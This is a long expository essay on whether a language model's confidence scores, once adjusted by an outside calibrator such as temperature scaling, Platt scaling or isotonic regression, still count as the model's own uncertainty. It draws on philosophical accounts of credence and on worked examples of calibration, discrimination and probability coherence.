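# Whether externally recalibrated confidence counts as a model's own uncertainty

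## What does it mean to recalibrate a model's confidence from outside?

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores to match how often its answers are right. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often produce scores that are too high. Engineers commonly correct this from outside by leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate component, called a calibrator, that converts the raw scores into corrected ones. Whether the calibrator is a single fitted constant or a second neural network, the user sees a number that the model itself did not produce.

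Suppose a pharmacist asks a model a four-option question, and the model answers B with a raw confidence of 0.97. The company running the service has tested the model on a few thousand past questions and found that answers scored near 0.97 were right about 70% of the time. The company's calibrator therefore converts 0.97 to 0.70, and the pharmacist sees "B (70% confident)". It is unclear whose confidence this is, because the model put 0.97 on B, the calibrator may be just a constant, which can't be confident of anything, and the engineers who fitted it have never seen this question.

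The research literature uses the term "confidence" loosely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, describe confidence as the model's belief that a particular prediction is correct, but they also list a separate model trained on the first model's representations as one way to estimate it. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) defines a confidence estimator as a model that estimates the probability that a different model's output is correct. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* makes the distinction most clearly, treating the estimate that "this prediction is correct" as conceptually separate from whatever made the prediction. The estimator and the predictor need not share any parameters, but they usually do because developers usually read the estimate off the predictor's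 own output. This habit makes it natural to speak of a model's confidence in itself.

### From logits to a score

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

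Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 unless someone changes it. Suppose the pharmacist's model gives "B" a logit of 4.575, gives "A", "C" and "D" logits of 0, and gives every other token a logit low enough to ignore. Since $e^{4.575}$ is about 97 and $e^0$ is 1, B gets 97/100, or 0.97, and the other letters get 0.01 each. With $T = 2.35$, the logit for B shrinks to about 1.95 and its exponential to about 7, so B gets 7/10, which is the 0.70 on the pharmacist's screen.

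Temperature is used both to sample text and to correct confidence scores. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions these uses side by side, and they are easy to confuse. The arithmetic is the same, but only the sampling temperature changes what the model does. When a program samples text, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the output more varied. Sampled at 2.35, the pharmacist's model would give an answer other than B three times in ten. When an engineer corrects scores, the answer B is already fixed, and dividing by 2.35 changes only the number shown next to it.

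### Where confidence comes from, and what happens to it next

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. In OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o-mini classifies the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" as Art with a probability of 97.23%, against 1.39% for Sports. For an answer of several tokens, the usual score is the product of their probabilities, which falls as answers get longer. In a variant called P(True), one of the methods in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), the same model is shown its answer and asked whether the answer is true, and the score is the probability of the token "True".

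Many commercial models do not expose these numbers. A reply on Google's developer forum to J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirmed that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns them. Anthropic has never provided them, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series returned the probability of the chosen token but not those of the alternatives.

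Stated confidence needs no such access, since the user just asks the model for a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models for their confidence, and they caution that the replies may partly reflect the wording of the prompt and the model's habit of following instructions. Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree, either by comparing them in pairs or by grouping those with the same meaning, as semantic entropy does. The last source of a confidence estimate is the activations, the internal values that the network computes while it processes text.

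Even before any recalibration, these places can give different confidence values for the same model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama model on school arithmetic problems. When asked once for its confidence, the model gave 98.8% on average but got only 65% of the answers right. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while scores built from its token probabilities separated them well.

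Several outside steps may follow. The first four listed are the standard ways of rescaling a score, and *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies all four.

- Temperature scaling divides the logits by one constant, which the engineer fits on questions with known answers.
- Platt scaling passes the score through a fitted S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.
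- Beta calibration does the same with a more flexible family of curves.
- Isotonic regression fits any curve that never slopes downward, so that a higher raw score never ends up below a lower one.
- A learned calibrator is a second model that reads the question and the answer and computes a fresh estimate that the answer is right.
- A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the model's activations.
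- Conformal prediction turns any score into a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen average rate.

### Two hundred questions

An outside step can improve the calibration or the discrimination of a model's confidence scores. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so 70% of the answers scored 0.7 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

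Take a model that answers 200 questions. It scores 100 of its answers at 0.99, and 80 of those are right. It scores the other 100 at 0.90, and 50 of those are right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

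$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The gaps here are 0.19 and 0.40, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.295.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Here, 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 80 × 50 = 4,000 of them, and 4,100 are ties, so AUROC is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or about 0.665.

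Isotonic regression fitted to these answers would replace every 0.99 with 0.80 and every 0.90 with 0.50. ECE would fall from 0.295 to 0, but AUROC would stay at 0.665 because the ranking of the answers wouldn't change. The scores would be accurate on average, but they wouldn't make it any easier to tell which answers are wrong. A cruder calibrator could score all 200 answers at 0.65, the overall accuracy, which would also give an ECE of 0 but would lower AUROC to 0.5.

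Something very similar happens with real models. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected the stated confidence of seven language models on 1,953 held-out responses and found an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610. Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.034 but left AUROC at 0.610. They also trained a calibrator, called Pinocchio, that reads the question and the response but has no access to the answering model's internals. It reached an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.107, so its scores were far better at picking out errors than the rescaled ones, though less well calibrated.

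In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studies models that choose among options supplied by software, and argues that an output such as "billing, 0.97" supports a claim about groups of decisions but not about any single one. The claim also depends on which group is measured. Brom used English data to set a score threshold above which at least 95% of decisions by Jev, a commercial model, should be right. When Brom applied that threshold to 51 other locales, it met the 95% target in 8. The pharmacist's 0.70 likewise describes the questions on which the company fitted its calibrator, and it applies to this question only as far as this question resembles those.

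### Four senses of "own"

When people say that a number is, or isn't, the model's own uncertainty, they may be thinking of where the number comes from, what scale it is on, how it is used, or whether the model has access to it.

A score is the model's own in source if the information in it comes from the model. If the pharmacist's 0.70 came from dividing logits by 2.35, then everything that distinguishes this question from the others came from the model, and one constant came from outside. Fitting that constant requires questions with known answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that the standard corrections gave a low ECE to nearly every confidence method tested, including methods whose raw scores were higher on wrong answers. The paper's explanation is that the calibrator itself learns from the labels. A learned calibrator can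 add much more than a constant. Something like Pinocchio could produce 0.70 without ever receiving the 0.97, in which case the model has contributed only the answer.

Scale concerns whether the model would itself attach that number to the answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case. On medical exam questions, a model's stated confidences ran from 0.5 to 1.0, and the best-fitting temperature was about 47.9, which compressed that range to roughly 0.50 to 0.62. The ranking of the answers did not change, so the information is still the model's, but a user would read 0.62 where the model wrote 1.0. The pharmacist's case is a milder version, in which the scale is also replaced and the source left intact.

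Use concerns what the model does. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and on one common understanding a credence helps to explain its holder's behaviour. The pharmacist's model would have answered B in the same words without the calibrator. But a corrected score can still track something that the model acts on. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's token probabilities on 1,000 factual questions, corrected them with a temperature of 4.1, and then repeated the questions with the option of declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and the corrected scores from the first round predicted when. At a corrected score of about 0.77, it was as likely to decline as to answer. Kumaran and colleagues call the corrected score an external readout of an internal confidence state. That seems fair, but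 GPT-4o never received the corrected score, and the 0.77 is itself on the corrected scale, so it can't settle which scale belongs to GPT-4o.

Access is the model's ability to report the uncertainty in question. A model can lack access even when the information is inside its network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while probes on their activations reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. A probe could thus give the pharmacist a confidence score of 0.70 based on the model's own activations, while the model, if asked, would claim to be certain. For this reason, some researchers separately measure faithful calibration, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026)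 defines as agreement between the confidence a model's words convey and its intrinsic confidence. Ordinary calibration instead compares scores with the facts. An outside correction is meant to make scores match the facts, and it can succeed while moving them further from any confidence the model would report.

A matching report doesn't prove much either. If the service pasted the corrected score into the conversation, the model could answer "70%" when the pharmacist asked how sure it was, but it would only be repeating a number it had just read.

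## Can a language model have degrees of belief?

A corrected score can match a model's own credence only if the model has one. If it has none, there is nothing inside the model to compare with the pharmacist's 0.70, and we can ask only whether 0.70 is accurate. Whether models have credences depends partly on what a credence is, which philosophers and economists dispute.

### Three accounts of credence

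On the mentalist account, a credence is a real psychological state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. Someone takes an umbrella because they are fairly sure it will rain and dislike getting wet. The pharmacist's model would have a credence in "B is correct" only if some state inside the network played this causal role.

The behaviourist account starts from choices. Suppose a bettor is indifferent between winning a dollar if B is correct and winning a dollar if a ball drawn from an urn is red, when 70 of the 100 balls are red. Their credence in B is then 0.7. Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to work back from preferences to credences in roughly this way, and Leonard Savage later gave the method its best-known form. As Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain, Savage treats an act as a function from states of the world to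 outcomes. If an agent's preferences among acts are consistent enough, there is exactly one credence function $P$ which, with a suitable utility function $u$, makes the agent prefer act $f$ to act $g$ just when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Consistency here includes transitivity, so an agent who prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. $P$ summarises the agent's choices and need not correspond to anything in the agent's head.

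A behaviourist always computes an agent's credences from outside, so they can't reject a corrected confidence of 0.70 just because it was computed outside the model. But a behaviourist fits the number to the agent's choices, while a calibrator fits it to which answers were right. The two numbers agree only if the model already acts as though it knew how often it was right.

Interpretationism also looks to behaviour but tolerates a looser fit. On this view, which Goldstein and Levinstein trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does, whatever its internal states are like. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some standard of rationality has to constrain the explanation, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could rationalise any behaviour. At one extreme, an agent has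 no beliefs if its response to one situation indicates nothing about its response to another.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive on whether language models act in a stable, goal-directed way. They don't think it matters that most models act only through text, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a more exact test, using medical diagnosis tasks. If the probability of disease that a model gives is its credence, that number should reflect everything the model has taken from the case that bears on its decision. An observer who knows the number should therefore be no better at predicting the model's choice after learning the patient's true condition. A higher probability should also make the model more likely to act. The paper proves that a model's choices meet both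 conditions if and only if they fit an agent who acts on that probability with some randomness. Models often failed the first condition, but the strongest failed it only slightly. Wilder concludes that describing models as having beliefs is useful, at least for simple tasks like these.

A model's degrees of belief need not be numbers that it can report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models act on a latent degree of belief which they may not hold as a probability. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) found that models behave as if they weighed the attributes of their options probabilistically, but have only limited ability to say which attributes drove a decision. Such a credence would be the model's own in the sense that the model uses it to make decisions, but the model would have only partial access to it.

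### Measuring a credence and eliciting a number

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. "The model is 90% confident" can't just be shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence about matters like who directed *Fight Club*, while a token probability concerns only which token comes next. Keeling and Street also reject the reading that the 90% is just a number engineers elicit from the model and tune until it is useful, without claiming to measure anything. They point out that the researchers often say they want honest models. Some also warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, and they would have little reason to worry about this if they wanted only calibrated numbers.

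This argument rests on researchers' motives, so it doesn't cover an engineer who has no interest in honesty and rescales scores only to decide which answers a human should check. That engineer needs no view about credences, and the literal reading is wrong in their case. Measuring and eliciting are still different, because they succeed under different conditions. Suppose the pharmacist's model is overconfident and really has a credence of 0.97 in B. An accurate measurement would return 0.97, while a calibrated score would be 0.70. The engineer needs 0.70 to decide whether a human should check the answer, but might need 0.97 to predict whether the model will look the answer up before giving it.

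Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences in the mentalist sense. They assume that software could realise the same kind of state that brains do. They give no weight to models' own reports, since training on human text could produce those reports in a system without credences. A better argument is that credences might best explain what models can do. If a model navigates a simulated space by text commands and then describes it correctly, it may have degrees of confidence about the layout, though statistical patterns in language might also explain its success. Probes add some support, since they can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. This shows that the information is present, but not that it takes the form of belief, let alone belief that comes in degrees.

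Their last claim is that, even if models have credences, the usual methods may not track them. A stated confidence is one random draw from several that the model could have produced, and the user's choice of sampling temperature distorts the spread of repeated answers. Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that credences are about propositions and token probabilities are about tokens. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and its first-token probabilities are:

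- 0.50 for "Yes"
- 0.10 for synonyms such as "Sure"
- 0.20 for "No" and its synonyms
- 0.12 for "probably"
- 0.08 for irrelevant tokens

Counting only the probability of "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50. Adding the probabilities of its synonyms gives 0.60, and dividing that by the total for yes and no gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Even the last one ignores "probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities.

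Recalibration avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what a score means. If answers scored near 0.97 are right 70% of the time, a calibrator can correct the score to 0.70 whether 0.97 reflects a credence, a habit of phrasing or something else. So successful recalibration is not evidence that the model has a credence.

### Four standards for a belief inside the network

The usual ways of eliciting credences from people give them a reason to be honest. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability $x$ might receive $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it doesn't. If their credence is $p$, they expect to receive $1 - p + 2px - x^2$, which is highest when $x = p$. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They propose looking for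 beliefs in the model's activations instead, and give four standards that a candidate representation can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the beliefs read from the representation should mostly be true. If they are credences, they should do well under a measure like the Brier score.
- **Coherence:** they should roughly obey logic and the probability laws, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
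- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the representation should work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output, so altering it should change the output in the way a change of belief would.

A probe can easily be accurate by accident. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a probe could be tracking a property such as "true and easy to verify online", which can follow much the same logical rules as "true".

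Corrected scores also do better by the accuracy standard. On questions that a model gets right 70% of the time, a constant score of 0.97 has a mean squared error of about 0.28, while a constant score of 0.70 has an error of 0.21. The corrected score therefore looks more like a good credence, although the calibrator produced the improvement. By the use standard, however, the corrected score differs from a credence, because changing the calibrator's output does not affect what the model does unless someone feeds the score back to it.

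*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards using probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and uniformity depended on training the probes on varied data. These results strengthen the mentalist case that Keeling and Street found inconclusive in 2024. They support belief-like states more than precise credences, because a direction that separates true from false needn't encode a probability.

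### Do models' probabilities obey the probability laws?

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any right answers, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, had GPT-4o generate uncertain claims, kept 517 after filtering and checking them, and paired each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader one. They tested six models on 400 of these claims and GPT-4o on 100. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a claim and its negation probabilities with sums that differed from 1 by more than 0.10 in 59% of cases, and the small Llama 3 model did so in 94%. GPT-4o gave the narrower claim a lower probability than the original only 66% of the time, with ties counting as failures.

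Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, the commercial decision model whose threshold failed to carry over to most other locales, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 test items had exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, they asked a question and its negation, such as "Is it true that the label is neutral?" and "Is it true that the label is not neutral?" The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Qwen's were off by 0.293 using its first-token probabilities and by 0.122 when it was asked to write the probabilities out.

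The direction of Qwen's errors also depended on the method. Its first-token probabilities favoured "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its written probabilities more often favoured "yes" to both. Li and colleagues therefore attribute part of the incoherence to the method used to read the model's probabilities. They also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

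A harder test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a news source is either careful or careless, and a model gives a 0.6 probability that the source is careful. It also gives the source's latest report a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if the source is careless. The model's overall probability that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven frontier models problems of this kind. The models had to infer the hidden fact from records, such as a source's past reports. They answered each part in a separate call, so no answer could influence another. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, which is $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$. If the model in the example had directly answered 0.80, the gap would be 1.39 − 1.05, or 0.34. Potash also asked some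 questions in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persists when the wording changes.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
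| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The persistent gap is a root mean square over a subset of questions, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap. GLM's came mostly from sensitivity to wording, while Gemini's judgments conflicted no matter how Potash phrased the question.

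In every model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When they were far apart, the calculated answer was usually better for Gemini, while the direct answer had the smaller average error for DeepSeek and Haiku. Accuracy therefore gives no general rule for deciding which answer is the model's real credence.

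Other tests look at how beliefs change. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how far new evidence shifted models' token probabilities, for instance between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as a speaker's favourite author. They compared each shift with the one Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own probabilities for the evidence. The correlation rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. Every model updated too little, typically less than half as much as it should have. The study covered only models without fine-tuning, and Imran and colleagues caution that token probabilities may not reflect the beliefs that guide action.

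In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used calibrated probes to read probabilities from 12 models. These probabilities needed only small adjustments to become fully coherent, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 across three subjects. But they trained the probes on labelled statements, including conditional statements labelled by a logical rule, so some of the coherence may come from the probes' training.

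### What would incoherence show?

People are incoherent too. They sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, and when they judge three or more exhaustive possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. Li and colleagues found the same excess in Jev, whose probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and the opposite in Qwen's first-token probabilities, which summed to 0.71. If incoherence ruled out credences, people wouldn't have any. A mentalist can accept that credences are sometimes incoherent. Savage's theorem strictly applies only to agents whose preferences meet its conditions, so a behaviourist has to treat both people and models as approximations of such agents. Herrmann and Levinstein take this view. They hold that people are coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful, and that models could be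 too.

Coherence alone doesn't prove much either. A system that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks even if it had no information about the items. A model can also be coherent because it is good at arithmetic. When Potash stated every probability in the synthetic problems, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. This shows that the models could do the calculation, but it is little evidence of what they believed beforehand.

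External recalibration can even make a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose a model judges three exclusive labels in separate yes/no questions and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1. A calibrator that applies a temperature of 2 to each answer turns these into 0.67, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.17. Each number might be better calibrated, but a coherent agent could not have all three as its credences.

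Incoherence limits how precisely anyone can state a model's credence. A model's probability for a statement and 1 minus its probability for the negation are two readings of the same credence. Li and colleagues found that these readings differed by 0.27 on average for Qwen's most confident answers, those its first-token probabilities scored below 0.1 or above 0.9. That is as large as the pharmacist's correction from 0.97 to 0.70, so for a model like this, no one could tell from token probabilities which of the two numbers was closer to its credence. For Jev's most confident answers, the difference was 0.018, so a correction of 0.27 would clearly move the score away from what the model itself reports.

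## What does rescaling change, and what does it leave alone?

An engineer can rescale a model's scores using a record of past answers marked right or wrong, whether or not the model has credences. The corrected number depends on both the scores and the record. How much of it comes from the model depends on how well the raw scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Fitting a temperature

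If the chosen option's logit leads the others by $d_1$, $d_2$ and so on, its score after temperature scaling is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the questions with known answers:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_T(y_i)$$

Here $p_T(y_i)$ is the corrected probability of the right option on question $i$. A right option with a probability of 0.97 adds 0.03 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum a lot.

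Suppose the model produced the same logits for every question in the company's record as it did for the pharmacist's, with the chosen option 4.575 ahead of each of the other three. The model got 70% of the questions right. At $T = 1$ the log loss is 1.40. It reaches its minimum of 0.94 at $T = 2.35$, where the score equals the accuracy. If the model had got 90% right, the best temperature would have been 1.39, and if it had got 50% right, 4.16. The logits are the same in all three cases, so the best temperature changes only because the model's record of right and wrong answers does.

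Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a single best temperature exists as long as the model got at least one question wrong. If it made no mistakes, the best temperature is zero, which raises every score to 1. A model could easily get every question in a small set right by luck, and the correction would then make overconfidence worse, so they suggest forbidding any correction that raises confidence.

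The method has been traced to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test yes/no forecasts. Cox fitted a multiplier, equivalent to $1/T$, which should be 1 for a calibrated forecaster. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular for neural networks. One image classifier in the paper had an ECE of 16.5%, which a single fitted temperature cut to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix, overfitted the validation data and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

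Temperature scaling is still a common default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training, and the Scikit-learn library now includes it. Some researchers minimise ECE instead of log loss, as Kumaran and colleagues did for GPT-4o, using 1,000 questions kept out of their main experiment. The choice may matter little. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) found that minimising either one gave very similar temperatures for six image classifiers, with values between 1.02 and 1.80 for ECE.

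### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling works on a single number $z$, such as a logit or the log-odds of a stated confidence, and fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

With two options and $b = 0$, this is temperature scaling with $a = 1/T$. The offset $b$ lets the engineer correct a model that is too confident even when its raw score is 0.5. Temperature scaling can't do this, because dividing log-odds of zero by any temperature leaves zero.

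Isotonic regression drops the fixed shape. It looks for the function $f$ that never slopes downward and minimises

$$\sum_i \left(f(s_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the raw score and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is a staircase. If answers scored 0.90 were right 60% of the time and an equal number scored 0.95 were right only 50% of the time, the curve can't go down between them, so it gives both groups 0.55.

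| Method | Input from the model | Fitted to labelled past answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | The logits of all the options | One constant |
| Platt scaling | One score | A slope and an offset |
| Isotonic regression | One score | The position and height of each step |

None of these methods takes the question as input. A fitted calibrator gives two questions the same corrected score if the model passes it the same values for both, even if one is about drug doses and the other about football.

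### Splitting the loss in two

A loss such as squared error penalises a score both for being on the wrong scale and for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Let $c(s)$ be the share of answers with score $s$ that are right. Then the average squared error splits exactly:

$$\text{average of }(s-y)^2 = \underbrace{\text{average of }(s-c(s))^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{average of }c(s)(1-c(s))}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

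Refinement error is low when answers with the same score are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that refinement error is the lowest loss anyone could reach by relabelling the scores, and that calibration error is how much the best relabelling would reduce the loss. So calibration error is the part of the loss that someone could remove with an unlimited record of past answers, without seeing the questions.

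Refinement measures discrimination, but unlike AUROC it ignores direction. If a model's scores were reliably higher on its wrong answers, AUROC would be below 0.5, but the scores would still carry information, and relabelling could reverse them so that higher scores went with right answers. Platt scaling does this whenever the fitted slope is negative. The information then comes from the model, but the record determines which end of the scale means "probably right".

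The split also shows how much of a correction comes from the model and how much from outside it. In the earlier example of 200 answers scored 0.99 or 0.90, the squared error is 0.303, of which 0.098 is calibration and 0.205 is refinement. Isotonic regression removes the 0.098. But replacing every score with 0.65, the overall accuracy, would already lower the error to 0.228, so the model's scores account for only the remaining 0.023 of the improvement. Berta and colleagues call this quantity sharpness, and it is a reasonable measure of how much of a corrected score comes from the model.

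### Does the model own the ordering?

A natural proposal is to attribute the ordering of the answers to the model and the scale to the calibrator. The pharmacist's model would then rank this answer among its other answers, and the calibrator would supply the figure of 0.70. This fits the usual case of an overconfident model with informative scores, but it works less well when the scores carry no information.

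Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Calibration Assessment and Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Events*, built such a case from 868 ice hockey games, of which the home team won 53%. They drew random numbers between 0.26 and 0.77 and treated them as forecasts of a home win. Their AUROC was 0.51, about what chance would give. Guthrie and Franck then fitted a slope and an offset on the log-odds scale, as in Platt scaling. The fitted slope was 0.07, which squeezed all the forecasts to between 0.51 and 0.55.

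Guthrie and Franck measure calibration by the probability, given the results, that a set of forecasts is calibrated. The correction raised this probability from almost 0 to 0.9989 for the random forecasts. They applied the same procedure to forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, which had an AUROC of 0.65 and the same original range. A fitted slope of 1.4 widened that range to between 0.18 and 0.84, and the corrected forecasts had a 0.9988 probability of being calibrated. By this measure, the random forecasts were as well calibrated after correction as the FiveThirtyEight forecasts.

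If a language model's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, a calibrator can map them all to the base rate, which is the model's overall accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, Platt scaling with a slope of zero would show 0.70 next to every answer. Calibration would be perfect, but AUROC would be 0.5. (Temperature scaling alone generally couldn't do this, since very high temperatures push the scores for four options towards 0.25.) The pharmacist, who sees one answer, can't tell whether 0.70 reflects anything about this question or is just the model's overall accuracy.

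The proposal still technically holds, because the ordering came from the model, but that ordering was worthless and all the information came from the calibrator's scale. The 0.70 is information about the model, much as a school's pass rate is information about its pupils, but none of it comes from the model's assessment of the question.

### When a temperature changes the order

The proposal also assumes that rescaling preserves the order of the model's answers by confidence. Temperature scaling can change that order when questions have three or more options. Suppose a model answers two three-option questions. On question A, the top logit is 1 above the second and 10 above the third. On question B, it is 1.8 above both of the others. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident in its answer to B (75% versus 73%), but at a temperature of 2, it is more confident in its answer to A (62%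 versus 55%).

| Temperature | Top score on A | Top score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.752 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.440 |

At a temperature of 1, the model looks slightly more confident on question B, but at 4 it looks clearly more confident on question A. A has one strong alternative answer and one very weak one, while B has two moderate ones, and a higher temperature makes both of B's alternatives competitive again. The order flips at a temperature of about 1.15, which is well within the range that Dabah and Tirer found for image classifiers.

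With only two options, changing the temperature can't reverse the order of two questions' scores. The score is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, which rises with the lead $d$ at every temperature $T$, so the question with the larger lead always scores higher. Order is also preserved when an engineer applies a temperature to a single score, such as a stated confidence. Isotonic regression never reverses two scores either, though it can make different scores equal.

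The common claim that temperature scaling never changes AUROC is therefore strictly true only for two options or a single score. Kumaran and colleagues make this claim about questions with four options. Part of the confusion may come from the word "ranking". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes temperature scaling as preserving the ranking of predictions, meaning that the top answer stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among corrections linear in the logits, only temperature scaling always keeps the top answer. But these results concern the options within one question, whereas AUROC compares scores across questions.

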